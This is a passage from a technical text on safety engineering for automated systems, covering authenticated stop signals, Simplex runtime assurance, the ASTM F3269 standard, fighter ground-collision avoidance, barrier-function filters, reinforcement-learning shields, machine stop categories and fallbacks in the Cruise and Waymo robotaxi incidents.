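**Authenticated commands.** The sender and receiver can share a secret number, which the sender combines with each message to calculate a short code. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. An attacker could still record a genuine message and resend it later, so each message needs a number that the receiver will accept only once. Authentication does not help if the attacker has taken over the computer that holds the secret. The Triton attackers, for example, took over a workstation that had genuine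 authority.

Authentication can also make a stop less reliable, because an expired secret could cause the receiver to reject a genuine command in an emergency. Where stopping is safe, designers can avoid this by authenticating permission to run instead. For example, the control station sends a fresh signed message every second, and the machine stops if none arrives for three seconds. As with the mixer's lid switch, losing the signal stops the machine, so an attacker who wants to keep it running has to forge messages. The drawback is more false stops, because any network fault that blocks the messages also stops the machine. A local emergency button should need no password, because anyone who can reach it may have to use it within a second, but restarting the machine can require both a key and an authenticated command.

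**A separate power path.** The stop should open a separately wired switch that the controlled computer cannot hold closed, such as a contactor in the motor's supply. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the computer can ignore the stop command. Like the mixer's relay, the contactor should open when its coil loses power. The computer may read the contactor's position but should not be able to change it.

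### When a learned monitor shares its data or sensors

Similar questions arise when a neural network checks another system. Suppose a driving system misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and a second network, which monitors it using the same camera images, misses one in 100. If the errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 encounters. But the pedestrians the driving system misses are likely to be hard to see, perhaps because they are in dark clothes or half hidden by a van. If the monitor misses half of those, both fail once in 2,000 encounters. The monitor's overall score would not reveal the problem, because it would still find 99% of all pedestrians.

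The monitor's value as a backup depends on how often it fails in the cases that the driving system gets wrong. By the method used earlier for clean test records, testers would need about 300 such cases without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the monitor's failure rate in these cases is at most 1%. If the driving system makes one error in every 1,000 encounters, collecting 300 cases would take about 300,000 encounters. Testers could stage difficult scenes instead, but the result would then depend on whether they had thought of the right difficulties.

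The driving system's network and the monitor's network can make the same errors if they share training data, even when their designs differ. If neither was trained on pictures of people in wheelchairs, both may fail to recognise them. Sharing a camera is worse in one respect, because better training cannot recover what mud on the lens hides. Radar or a laser scanner gives the monitor a separate source of information, although heavy rain may degrade several kinds of sensor together. Shared infrastructure is the easiest dependency to overlook. If the monitor runs on the same computer as the driving system, or takes its updates from the same server, the same computer crash or attacker can disable both.

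Cost used to be a major obstacle to N-version programming. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many versions of a program now that large language models, which generate text and code, have made each one cheap to produce. But versions from one model come from the same training, and Knight and Leveson found shared mistakes even among students at universities 3,000 miles apart. Generating more versions will not remove a misunderstanding that they all contain. Developers can measure how much the extra versions help as Knight and Leveson did in the 1980s, by running them on the same inputs and counting how often they fail together.

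## Runtime monitors that switch controllers or correct actions

A runtime monitor checks a running system against stated limits and intervenes when the system is about to break them. When it trips, it can hand control to a simpler controller. A related design corrects the proposed action and leaves the original controller in charge. Two programs that solve the same hard problem may make the same mistakes, but a monitor can have an easier problem to solve. A monitor for a self-driving car, for example, only has to work out whether the car can still stop in time, not find the best way through traffic. A small program may manage this even when nobody can verify the driving software.

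### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller that performs well but is unverified with a simple, lower-performing one that engineers have verified using the proof and test methods described earlier. A monitor chooses which of the two controls the machine. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto, Sha and others on upgrading control software safely while it runs. In 2001 Sha applied the design to aerospace and described it as "using simplicity to control complexity".

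The monitor has to act before the machine reaches a dangerous state, because by then the simple controller may be unable to save it. The important boundary is therefore the edge of the recoverable region, which contains every state from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on. If the monitor checks every τ seconds, the switching condition is:

The complex controller may stay in charge only if every state it could reach in the next τ seconds is in the recoverable region.

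The condition covers the worst the complex controller could do, however unlikely, so engineers do not need to understand how that controller works. It can be a neural network or a program bought without its source code. Engineers do need to know the machine's physical limits, such as its maximum acceleration.

### Finding the recoverable region

One way to define the region is with a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a nonnegative number that cannot rise while the simple controller is running. The number behaves like the total energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction. If every state whose number is below a certain threshold is safe, a machine that starts below that threshold will stay safe while that controller runs.

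Suppose that a drone flies along a corridor and must stay within 5 metres of the centre line. Let x be its distance from the line in metres and v its sideways speed in metres per second. The simple controller gives it a sideways acceleration of −x − v, which pushes it back towards the line and slows its sideways movement. A suitable Lyapunov function is

V = x² + v²

Its rate of change is

dV/dt = 2xv + 2v(−x − v) = −2v²

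This is never positive, so V cannot rise. While V is at most 25, x cannot exceed 5, so all states with V up to 25 are recoverable.

Now suppose the drone is 3 metres from the line and moving outwards at 3 m/s. V is 18, well inside the region. But the monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds, and the complex controller could accelerate the drone outwards at up to 8 m/s². By the next check the drone could be 3.34 metres out and moving at 3.8 m/s, which would make V about 25.6, outside the region, so the monitor must switch now. If the drone were moving outwards at 2.5 m/s, V would be about 21.7 at worst by the next check, and the complex controller could keep running.

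The region also depends on the motors. At the region's edge, the simple controller may command an acceleration of 7.1 m/s². If the motors could deliver only 5 m/s², the argument would hold only up to a V of 12.5, and the monitor would have to switch much earlier.

A Lyapunov function often covers only part of the recoverable region. A drone that crosses the centre line at 7 m/s has a V of 49, and the monitor would take control away unnecessarily, since the simple controller would turn the drone round 3.8 metres from the line. Engineers can look for a function that fits the region better. Most of that extra work is done before the flight, and in the air the monitor still only calculates a number and compares it with a limit.

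### NASA's proof of the design

Researchers at NASA have verified the general Simplex design with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, show that the machine always stays safe if its designers can establish three things:

1. The machine starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition holds or the simple controller can take over successfully.
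2. Between checks, the machine stays safe whatever the complex controller does. If the monitor's condition then fails, the simple controller can still take over successfully.
3. After such a handover, the simple controller keeps the machine safe for as long as it runs.

The proof treats the complex controller as a black box with known limits, so it holds whether or not the controller is a neural network. Slagel and colleagues also proved a version in which the monitor can return control to the complex controller.

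In one of their examples, a drone meets another coming the other way and has to move aside. Suppose the two must always be at least 18 metres apart, either along the route or sideways, neither flies faster than 10 m/s, and the first can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s². It needs 3 seconds to move 18 metres aside. With half a second between checks, the drones could approach each other at a combined 20 m/s for 3.5 seconds and cover 70 metres. To preserve the 18-metre separation, the simple controller must take over while they are still 88 metres apart.

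Another example is a fixed-wing drone that must stay inside a circular airspace. The unverified controller may fly the drone in an inner circle, and the simple controller turns it back if it enters the surrounding ring. The ring must be as wide as the distance the drone can fly between checks plus twice its largest turning radius. For a drone with a top speed of 28 m/s that turns at half a radian (about 29°) a second and has half a second between checks, the ring is 126 metres wide. In an airspace 326 metres in radius, the unverified controller could fly only within 200 metres of the centre, which is 38% of the area. Slagel and colleagues describe their bound on the ring as generous, so a more careful analysis might allow a narrower ring.

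Trying to verify such examples can reveal requirements a designer missed. While verifying a drone that follows another, Slagel and colleagues found an upper limit on the time between checks.

The proof assumes that the simple controller behaves as its model describes, that the monitor never checks late, and that speeds stay within their bounds. The examples simplify flight to one or two dimensions and assume that the other drones stay on simple courses. Slagel and colleagues do not address the many difficulties of putting such a design into an industrial system. They proved that the three conditions are sufficient, but engineers still have to show that a real aircraft meets them.

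### The parts of ASTM F3269-21

ASTM International, an American standards organisation, has turned the design into a standard. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (F3269-21, second edition, 2021) uses "run-time assurance" for the whole approach and "complex function" for the unverified part. Four trusted parts surround the complex function, which can be anything that has not gone through aviation's usual checks.

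The **input manager** checks data from sensors, some of them unreliable, and gives the other parts only the data that passes. For example, it can compare independent measurements with a model of how the aircraft moves. If a drone's satellite receiver shows it jumping 200 metres in a second while its accelerometers show steady flight, at least one of these sensors is wrong.

The **safety monitor** watches the complex function, the aircraft or both. Crossing its trigger threshold starts a recovery. The threshold lies inside the bounds that the aircraft must never cross, and if the aircraft does cross them, the run-time assurance system has failed.

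The gap between the threshold and the boundary has to allow for every delay. Suppose a drone flies at 30 m/s and needs 50 metres to turn away from a boundary. If the sensors take 0.2 seconds to respond, the monitor 0.1 and the recovery function 0.3, the drone will fly another 18 metres before it starts to turn. The threshold must be at least 68 metres inside the boundary.

The monitor directs the **switch** to pass on the output of either the complex function or a recovery function. The **recovery function** keeps the aircraft in a safe state. It may end the flight or continue it with reduced capabilities. The first edition, from 2017, advised manufacturers to keep the recovery commands as simple as practicable.

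The trusted parts need the assurance level that the complex function's job would otherwise require. Nagarajan and colleagues explain, for instance, that all four parts must meet level A if an error in that job could be catastrophic. The manufacturer can therefore concentrate the most expensive checks on a small amount of software. It can also update the complex function after the first certification without repeating most of the work.

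Protection exists only where a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. Suppose a drone's monitor works at every height, but its recovery function is a parachute that needs 100 metres to open. Below 100 metres, the monitor can still detect a problem, but the parachute cannot open in time. The designer has to add another recovery function for low flight or forbid the complex function from flying the drone below that height.

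Designers may also combine several monitors, but then a monitor for avoiding the ground may command a climb while one for avoiding other aircraft commands a descent. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, prefer several simple monitors to a single "mother of all" monitor, because simple ones are easier to verify. Their design resolves conflicts by ranking the consequences, and protects human life ahead of the aircraft. The ranking requires another trusted component, which has to choose correctly for every combination of alarms. Nagarajan and colleagues list how to choose between competing monitors and recovery functions as a problem that needs more research.

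### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best-known success of this approach is in fighter aircraft. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious after a tight turn. Such accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over just before a crash becomes unavoidable, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot.

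ASTM's standard includes ground collision avoidance as an example. It also allows a human to take the place of the complex function, as the pilot does in the fighter.

| Part in the ASTM standard | Equivalent in the fighter |
|---|---|
| Complex function | The pilot |
| Input manager | Checks on position, attitude and other data |
| Safety monitor | Predicted recovery path, compared with a terrain map |
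| Switch | Transfer of control to the autopilot and back |
| Recovery function | Roll to wings level, then a 5 g pull-up |

The monitor repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that point. Skoog's *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* divides the prediction into a short delay, the roll and pull-up, and a straight climb. The calculation accounts for the aircraft's weight, configuration and available thrust. The system also collects the terrain heights ahead, keeps the highest point at each distance and allows for errors in both the map and the prediction. It begins the recovery when the predicted path comes too close to the terrain.

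This is the Simplex switching condition in practice. The system only has to predict whether a pull-up will still work if it waits any longer, not what the pilot will do over the next minute.

### When a pull-up becomes a nuisance

Earlier systems relied on the pilot to react to a warning, so they could not help an unconscious pilot. They also gave too many false warnings. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported that pilots soon learned to ignore the warnings or switched the systems off.

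The developers of Auto GCAS therefore set three priorities, which Shapiro lists in order in *Point of Recovery*: do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's guide to open-source versions, explains why preventing collisions comes last. If the system cannot verify the aircraft's attitude, an automatic pull-up could fly the aircraft into the ground, so the system disables itself. If it interferes too often, pilots will turn it off and lose all the protection.

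The trip threshold formula, p > C/(C + H), leads to a similar conclusion once C, the harm from a false stop, includes this loss of protection. A pilot who switches the system off because of an unnecessary pull-up has no protection on later flights. A designer who considered only a single flight would set the system to trip early, because one unnecessary pull-up does little harm by itself and a crash usually kills the pilot. Waiting adds little risk as long as the aircraft can still recover, and it gives the pilot time to remove the doubt by pulling up.

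To decide how late the system should intervene, the developers asked pilots to fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort limit. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, report that the pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The developers measured the limit in time, whereas earlier efforts had used height. An aircraft descending at 200 m/s loses 300 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 20 m/s loses only 30. A fixed height would therefore be either too low for the first aircraft or so high that the system would constantly intervene unnecessarily in the second.

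The resulting "nuisance budget" is the time between the moment when pilots would no longer consider a pull-up a nuisance and the last moment when it would clear the ground. Aviation Today (2018) gives 1.5 seconds as the last point at which an alert pilot could prevent a crash, so a pilot who has not reacted by then probably needs help.

In interviews with 15 test pilots, Lyons and colleagues found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to their trust in the system. The pilots also liked two arrows on the display that move together as a pull-up approaches. Lyons and colleagues warn that these arrows could encourage pilots to fly closer to the ground. If pilots use a safeguard to take greater risks, it will prevent fewer accidents than its designers calculated.

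### The record of Auto GCAS

Shapiro reports that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. The method used earlier for clean test records gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one pull-up in 560 would fail under similar conditions. The result is weaker evidence about emergencies that the testers did not stage.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. Shapiro describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from over 3 miles to under 4,400 feet, and he was less than four seconds from the ground when the system pulled the jet up.

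Counting saves always involves some judgement, as does counting a defibrillator's "appropriate" treatments. The judgement is more reliable here because the system waits until almost the last moment, when few pilots would still have recovered by themselves. The FAA VAIL Project also claims that no F-16 with the system flew into the ground in its first eight years of service. The developers had aimed lower, to prevent 98% of the accidents in the historical record.

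Letting pilots override a recovery turned out to be dangerous. The test team at first let pilots override the system at any time, but changed its mind after tests. *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems*, from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, quotes Skoog as saying that even a slight push in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum altitude. According to Lockheed Martin, the system in service still has a pilot override.

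Light aircraft cannot climb as steeply as a fighter, so they need a different recovery function. They fly more slowly and can turn in less space, so their systems choose between a straight climb and climbing turns to the left or right. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2024), LeClair, Stone and Winiecki report few nuisance activations during 61.3 hours of testing an experimental version over 53 flights. They argue that US regulators could certify such systems with few changes to existing rules. The trial was too short to measure how many lives the system would save, because fatal accidents of all kinds in US general aviation occur only about once in 100,000 flight hours.

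### Monitoring a neural network on a taxiway

Auto GCAS relies on a good terrain map and a well-understood aircraft, but a monitor for a neural network may have less to rely on. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a network that steers an aircraft on the ground by using camera images to estimate its distance from the centre line. Cofer's team deliberately trained the network on images from only the morning or only the afternoon, then tested it at another time of day.

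Three monitors estimated the aircraft's position by other means: satellite navigation, conventional image processing and acceleration measurements. The system used the estimate with the smallest expected error. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data. In the demonstrations, the monitors intervened when the badly trained network steered off course.

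The monitors could slow the aircraft as well as stop it. At a lower speed the aircraft needs less room to stop, and the network and the monitors have time to improve their estimates. This avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway, where a stationary aircraft can be a hazard to others.

Cofer also asks whether engineers can make the monitors and the backup simpler to verify than the network. They probably can on the taxiway, since three established methods can measure the distance from the line. A network that recognises pedestrians would be much harder to monitor, because the monitor would also have to recognise pedestrians. The Simplex architecture keeps the trusted part small only if checking for danger is easier than doing the task.

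### Safety filters and barrier functions

Handing over control completely can be more drastic than the situation requires. A safety filter instead changes each proposed action as little as possible to keep it within safe limits. It often uses a barrier function, h(x), which is zero or more when the state x is safe and negative when it is not. The filter chooses the action nearest to the proposed one for which

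dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from danger, where h is large, but only slowly as h approaches zero, and not at all at zero. If the condition always holds, h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never becomes negative.

For a slow robot approaching a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. If α is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 5 m/s from 10 metres away and up to 1 m/s from 2 metres away. If its controller commands 3 m/s, the filter leaves the command unchanged at 10 metres and reduces it to 1 m/s at 2 metres.

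A car cannot change its speed instantly, so its barrier function has to include the stopping distance. A car with speed v and maximum braking b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. If the obstacle is d metres away, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2b)

At 50 metres from the obstacle with 6 m/s² of braking, h is zero at a speed of √(2 × 6 × 50), or 24.5 m/s. This is the highest safe speed. If the brakes respond half a second late, the car first travels another v/2 metres, so the limit becomes

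v/2 + v²/12 = 50

which gives 21.7 m/s. In more familiar units, the delay lowers the limit from 88 to 78 km/h.

Below that limit, the filter's behaviour depends on α. Suppose that the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres from the obstacle, with no delay. It needs 33.3 metres to stop, so h is 16.7. For this function, the filter's condition limits the acceleration to

b(αh/v − 1)

With α at 2 per second, the car may still accelerate at up to 4 m/s². With α at 1 it must brake at 1 m/s², and with α at 0.5 at 3.5 m/s². All three settings prevent the collision. With a higher α, the driving software runs without correction for longer, but the car then brakes later and harder.

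An aircraft's controls affect its height even less directly, because they first change the aircraft's attitude and then its direction of flight. An "exponential" barrier function deals with this by limiting how quickly the rate of approach can change. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) tested one in simulations with randomly varied conditions. The filter prevented 99.88% of ground collisions, with no nuisance activations and without exceeding the aircraft's limits.

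The 99.88% refers to simulated accidents, while the 98% that the Auto GCAS developers aimed for refers to real ones, whose causes were often messy, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, the result suggests that a filter can share control with the pilot without constantly getting in the way, which was the main worry about automatic systems.

A safety filter interferes less than Simplex does, but it has to calculate a correction every fraction of a second from a model of how the machine responds to its controls. A Simplex monitor may only need to compare a value with a limit, and its recovery function can be a single well-tested manoeuvre.

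### Shields for reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards for good results. It may do a lot of damage before it learns to avoid harmful actions. A shield blocks actions that could lead to an unsafe state, either by removing them from the program's choices or by replacing them with safe ones.

Designers often build shields for problems with a limited number of states. They start with a list of the unsafe states, then add every state from which no action is sure to avoid the listed states. They repeat this until the list stops growing. The shield then allows only actions that cannot lead to a state on the list.

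For example, suppose a robot works in a corridor with a charger at one end. Each move takes it one metre and uses one unit of charge, and it must never run out of charge away from the charger. A robot 2 metres away with 1 unit left has not failed yet, but it can no longer reach the charger. Working backwards, the designer finds that the robot is safe only if it has at least as many units as metres to go. If the robot is 3 metres away with 4 units, the shield blocks a move away from the charger, because that would leave it 4 metres away with 3 units. If it has 5 units at that distance, the shield allows the move.

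If the wheels slip on one move in ten, wasting the unit of charge, a strict shield would never let the robot leave the charger because it has to allow for a slip on every move. A probabilistic shield permits a small risk instead. From 3 metres away, the robot fails to get back 27% of the time with 3 units, 5% with 4 and 0.9% with 5, so a 1% limit would require 5 units. The limit has to be chosen carefully because small risks add up over many trips. A robot that took a 1% risk on each of 100 trips would have a 63% chance of running out of charge at least once.

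A shield can protect the robot during training and afterwards. But if the shield always replaces bad actions during training, the program may never learn to avoid them and could be dangerous without the shield. Designers can penalise the program for proposing blocked actions, or make sure nobody can remove the shield.

### Where switching and correcting fail

Monitors and filters depend on their sensors. If the car with 6 m/s² of braking approaches an obstacle at 24.5 m/s and its sensor shows 50 metres when the true distance is 40, the car will brake as hard as it can and still hit the obstacle at 11 m/s. An input manager can catch some errors by comparing sensors, but the system then needs something safe to do without reliable data. Auto GCAS can disable itself because a pilot is flying the aircraft, but a driverless car that depends on its monitor can't safely do the same.

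The model can be wrong even if the sensors are right. On a wet road, the same car might brake at only 3 m/s². It would then reach the obstacle at 17.3 m/s, even though the filter calculated correctly. A proof would not help, because it would use the same wrong braking figure.

If designers assume the worst, with a wet road, a half-second delay and a 10-metre error in distance, the highest safe speed at 50 metres falls from 24.5 to 14.1 m/s. On a dry day with good sensors, most of that reduction is unnecessary, and people who find the car too slow may look for a way to disable the filter. It is better to measure the road's grip and adjust the limit, although this makes the trusted part more complex and adds another sensor that can fail.

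Rapid switching is mainly a problem for Simplex. In the corridor, the complex controller could keep pushing the drone outwards while the simple one kept bringing it back, with control switching between them several times a second. The usual remedy is to set a lower threshold for returning control to the complex controller. For instance, the monitor might switch to the simple controller when V could exceed 25, and switch back only when V has fallen below 10. If the monitor keeps having to switch to the simple controller, something is probably wrong with the complex one, as ASTM's first edition warned.

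A filter can get stuck in a different way. If an obstacle stands between a robot and its goal, the controller may keep commanding the robot to go straight ahead while the filter keeps reducing its speed to zero. The robot is safe but never goes round the obstacle, because the filter corrects one action at a time and does not plan a route.

The hardest problem is defining "safe". Limits on distance, temperature and height are easy to specify. Some rules about the past also work if the system keeps a record, as a pain pump does with the total dose. But nobody can write a barrier function that is positive for honest medical advice and negative for misleading advice. Gates on software agents' actions, discussed in a later section, often face this problem.

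Even a physical limit can leave out something important. The braking function depends on speed and the distance ahead, so its value would be close to the safest possible for a car stopped on a level crossing with a clear road in front of it, even if a train is coming.

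## Where a system goes when switching off is not safe

A car that stops on a level crossing would be safer if it drove another ten metres. Designers therefore have to decide both when a safety function should trip and where the system can safely end up. This is easy for a mixer, since a motor without power stays still. Other machines have to stop in a particular way or reach a particular place before they are safe, and they need electricity and working parts to do it.

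### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The right one depends on the risk assessment and the machine's function, according to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*.

A category 0 stop cuts power to the actuators at once. It suits a machine that quickly comes to rest by itself, such as a slow conveyor belt, and it works even if the control software has crashed. It would be a bad choice for a crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet, because the steel would fall.

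A category 1 stop uses power to halt the machine, then cuts the power. This suits a heavy roller whose motor can stop it in five seconds but which would coast for a minute without power. Industrial robots use this kind of stop too. The robot manual reproduced in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes one in which the motors brake the arm and the controller cuts their power after about one second.

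The braking may depend on the same control system that has just gone wrong. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes the controlled part of a category 1 stop as not safety-relevant, and warns people to stay out of the area while the machine coasts. If the motors fail to brake a robot arm moving at 2 m/s, the arm could travel 2 metres before the power goes off. The fence has to be far enough away to allow for this.

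A category 2 stop halts the machine and leaves the power on. It suits a robot arm that pauses between two production steps while holding a windscreen, because the motors keep the arm in position. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* adds that the company's arms stay on their planned path as they slow down. But a fault in a powered motor could start the arm moving again, and wenglor's *Stop Category* rules out category 2 for emergency shutdowns.

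### The minimal risk condition

A car on a motorway needs more than a way to stop its motor. When an automated vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the usual definition from the engineering society SAE International, which describes a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash.

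An automated vehicle may end a trip because it has broken down or left its operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and other conditions its designers intended it for. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 such reasons, including a failed sensor, a lost radio connection, sudden ice and passengers who interfere with the controls.

A minimal risk condition is the one with the lowest risk available at the time, which may still be high. The British standards body BSI first defined it as a condition in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". Five months later, in *Minimal risk condition* (2020), BSI said only that the condition reduces the risk. Brettin and colleagues also distinguish it from a safe state. A car that stops in the fast lane because it can do nothing else may have reached its minimal risk condition without being safe.

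### What each fallback needs to keep working

The fallbacks can be ranked by how much of the vehicle must still be working. Those that require more usually leave the vehicle in a better place.

| Fallback | An example of when to use it | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with limits, for instance slowly to the next exit | One of two power supplies has failed | Sensors on all sides, route planning, steering, brakes and motor, for several minutes |
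| Pull over | The vehicle has left its design conditions but can still see the hard shoulder | Sensors covering the shoulder and nearby traffic, steering, brakes and usually the motor, for perhaps 30 seconds |
| Stop in lane | The sensors can no longer show whether the shoulder is clear | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in the lane, for a few seconds |

Even a car's most basic fallback, braking to a stop, needs steering. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) round a bend with a radius of 500 metres when its steering fails and the wheels straighten. If it brakes hard, at 8 m/s², it needs 56 metres to stop. By then it is about 3 metres to the side of where it should be, which puts most of it in the next lane or off the road.

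In an ordinary car, the driver can usually still turn the wheel by hand and press a brake pedal with a direct hydraulic link. A driverless car has nobody to do this, so its steering, brakes and power supply must be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a component fails. One common approach uses two power supplies, each able to run its own steering motor, brake circuit and computer. If the two halves disagree, the vehicle needs another way to identify the faulty one, since there is no third channel to outvote it.

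Kröger and Brettin recommend using different designs for duplicated parts, where appropriate, to limit common-cause failures. They give the example of emergency diesel generators in nuclear plants.

After the first failure, the vehicle has no backup left, so its risk depends on how long it keeps driving. If the remaining half fails at a rate of 10^-5 an hour, the probability of a failure during a 30-second pull-over is about 1 in 12 million. If the vehicle drives on for two hours to finish its trip, the probability is 1 in 50,000, or 240 times as high.

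### A drone's choices

A stopped car can stay where it is without power, but a multirotor drone has to keep its motors running until it lands. If the drone loses contact with its operator, it can hover, return, land where it is, or end the flight by stopping its motors or opening a parachute.

Hovering gives a drone's operator time to restore a lost connection. It depends on the motors, a reliable position estimate and a charged battery. It is not a safe state, because the drone can't keep hovering once the battery runs down.

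Returning also requires a clear path and enough charge. Suppose a drone is 3 km from home and flies at 12 m/s. In still air it gets back in just over four minutes, but against a wind of 7 m/s it takes ten. If the battery has eight minutes left, the drone will come down 600 metres short, at an unplanned spot. The fallback program therefore has to estimate the wind before it chooses to return.

Landing at once uses less charge than flying on, but the drone needs information about what is below it. Landing in a field is fine, but landing on a motorway or a playground may be worse than flying on.

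Ending the flight needs the fewest working parts. A drone that stops its motors at 50 metres without a parachute falls for about three seconds and, ignoring air resistance, hits the ground at 31 m/s. This can be right if the drone is out of control and heading for a crowd but still above empty ground. The best order of the four options depends on the fault as well as the place. For example, a drone that has lost satellite positioning may be unable to return or hold its position but still able to land.

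### A Cruise taxi pulls over with a pedestrian underneath

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi could not have predicted the accident, according to the engineering firm Exponent, whose reconstruction of the crash is summarised in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Exponent found that the taxi's sensors detected the first collision and that the taxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her.

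The taxi then stopped, but its software had classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres) and severely injured her, Fortune (2024) reported.

Pulling over makes sense after many side impacts because it takes the passengers out of traffic. The taxi had already stopped in its lane, which was the right fallback, but it then moved because it had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. By the trip threshold formula, even a small probability that someone was under the car should have kept it still, because dragging a person does far more harm than blocking a lane.

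In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) survey incidents in which automated vehicles stopped badly. They blame the extra harm in this incident on the taxi's sudden stop. That seems wrong, because the dragging began when the taxi moved again.

*No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (SiliconANGLE, 2024) reports that California's regulators suspended Cruise's permits and that the law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed how the company had dealt with them. Cruise said the evidence did not establish that its staff intended to mislead the regulators, but that staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud when they played, or tried to play, the video. It said that understanding where it had fallen short would help it strengthen its protocols and improve its technology.

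One possible remedy is a rule that a vehicle must stay still after any collision that might involve a person, until somebody has checked underneath it. This rule is simple, but it would leave more vehicles blocking the road after minor bumps.

### Waymo taxis stop during a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) described Waymo's driverless taxis stopping at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

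Waymo programs its taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a taxi sometimes asks for a "confirmation check" before it crosses. eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* quotes a company statement saying that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some taxis waited for an answer and added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the power cut had also knocked out mobile networks.

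Long delays can build up when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose that staff can answer 60 requests a minute and usually receive 20. If a power cut raises requests to 80 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 taxis are waiting and a new request takes ten minutes to reach the front. Asking for help is a good fallback when taxis run into trouble separately, but a power cut affects many at once and, like a common-cause failure, defeats the safeguard.

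Waymo told its taxis to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. It also suspended the service until the next evening. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo later announced a software update to help the taxis cross dark junctions "more decisively", and promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders. The update should reduce needless stops, but if taxis ask for fewer checks, staff will have fewer chances to catch a mistake.

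Waymo had about 1,000 taxis in the city, and Axios raised the possibility that hundreds could block emergency services after an earthquake or fire. Smaller incidents suggest the concern is reasonable. Tandon and colleagues describe about ten driverless taxis that stopped together in San Francisco's narrow North Beach streets in 2023. They also cite a 2026 news report from Austin of a vehicle obstructing an ambulance crew on its way to a fatal shooting. A fallback designed only to reduce the risk of a collision does not account for such delays.

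### Choosing a fallback is a driving decision

Both companies' taxis could stop. Deciding whether to stay stopped, pull over or carry on was harder, because it required understanding the surroundings.

Suppose a car develops a fault on a motorway and help is 30 minutes away. If other traffic hits a car stopped in its lane once every 5,000 minutes on average, the risk during the wait is about 0.6%. On the shoulder, the rate is once every 100,000 minutes, so the risk is 0.03%. Pulling over adds a 0.1% risk of a crash on the way, for a total of 0.13%. This is much lower than 0.6%, so the car should pull over. But if the fault has disabled the sensors on that side, the risk of pulling over might be 1%, and the car should stay in its lane.

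The first two rates depend on the road. Kröger and Brettin point out that stopping in lane is more dangerous on a motorway than on a city street because other traffic is moving faster. The third depends on what the car can still detect. To compare the options, the fallback software has to recognise the road, nearby traffic and its own faults, and these tasks are among the problems designers hoped to avoid by stopping the car.

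A car could avoid this decision by always braking in a straight line. Several members of Brettin's team had earlier simulated this response for a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street with another vehicle behind it, and they concluded that it could be unsafe. Brettin and colleagues argue that a vehicle that stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop in a good place.

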